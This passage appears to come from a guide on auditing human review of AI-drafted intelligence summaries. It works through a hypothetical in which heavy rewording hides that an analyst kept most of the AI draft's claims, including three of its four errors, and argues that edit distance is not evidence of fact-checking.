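### Heavy editing with errors missed

Suppose an analyst receives a draft with all four errors. The analyst moves the main judgement to the top, shortens the sentences and changes 64% of the words. The released summary correctly says that a transfer is "possible", but it still has the wrong date and the wrong source for the cargo, and it doesn't mention the dissent.

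The analyst kept 18 of the AI draft's 20 claims but reworded them, so edit distance shows almost no reliance on the AI even though the analyst relied on its content. The analyst changed one claim, the "confirmed" transfer, and removed one about the port's cranes. Three of the four errors remained.

Why the errors survived depends on what else the record shows:

- If the analyst opened only the report about the transfer, they probably spent their time on style and didn't check the rest. This is the clearest case of overreliance, since the other reports were available.
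- If the analyst opened all ten reports and marked nothing else as wrong, they may have checked the draft and overlooked the errors. Directing other analysts to the altered passages would show whether the errors were too hard to find.
- If the analyst marked the date as doubtful but left it in, they detected the error and failed to correct it. They may have run out of time after rewriting everything else.

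The rewriting might also make a second reviewer less suspicious of the summary, because it no longer reads like AI output. Four errors are too few to grade one analyst, so the agency should compare the share of words changed with the share of errors corrected across all 200 AI-assisted summaries. If heavy editors correct no more errors than light editors, the agency shouldn't treat the amount of editing as a sign that anyone has checked the facts.
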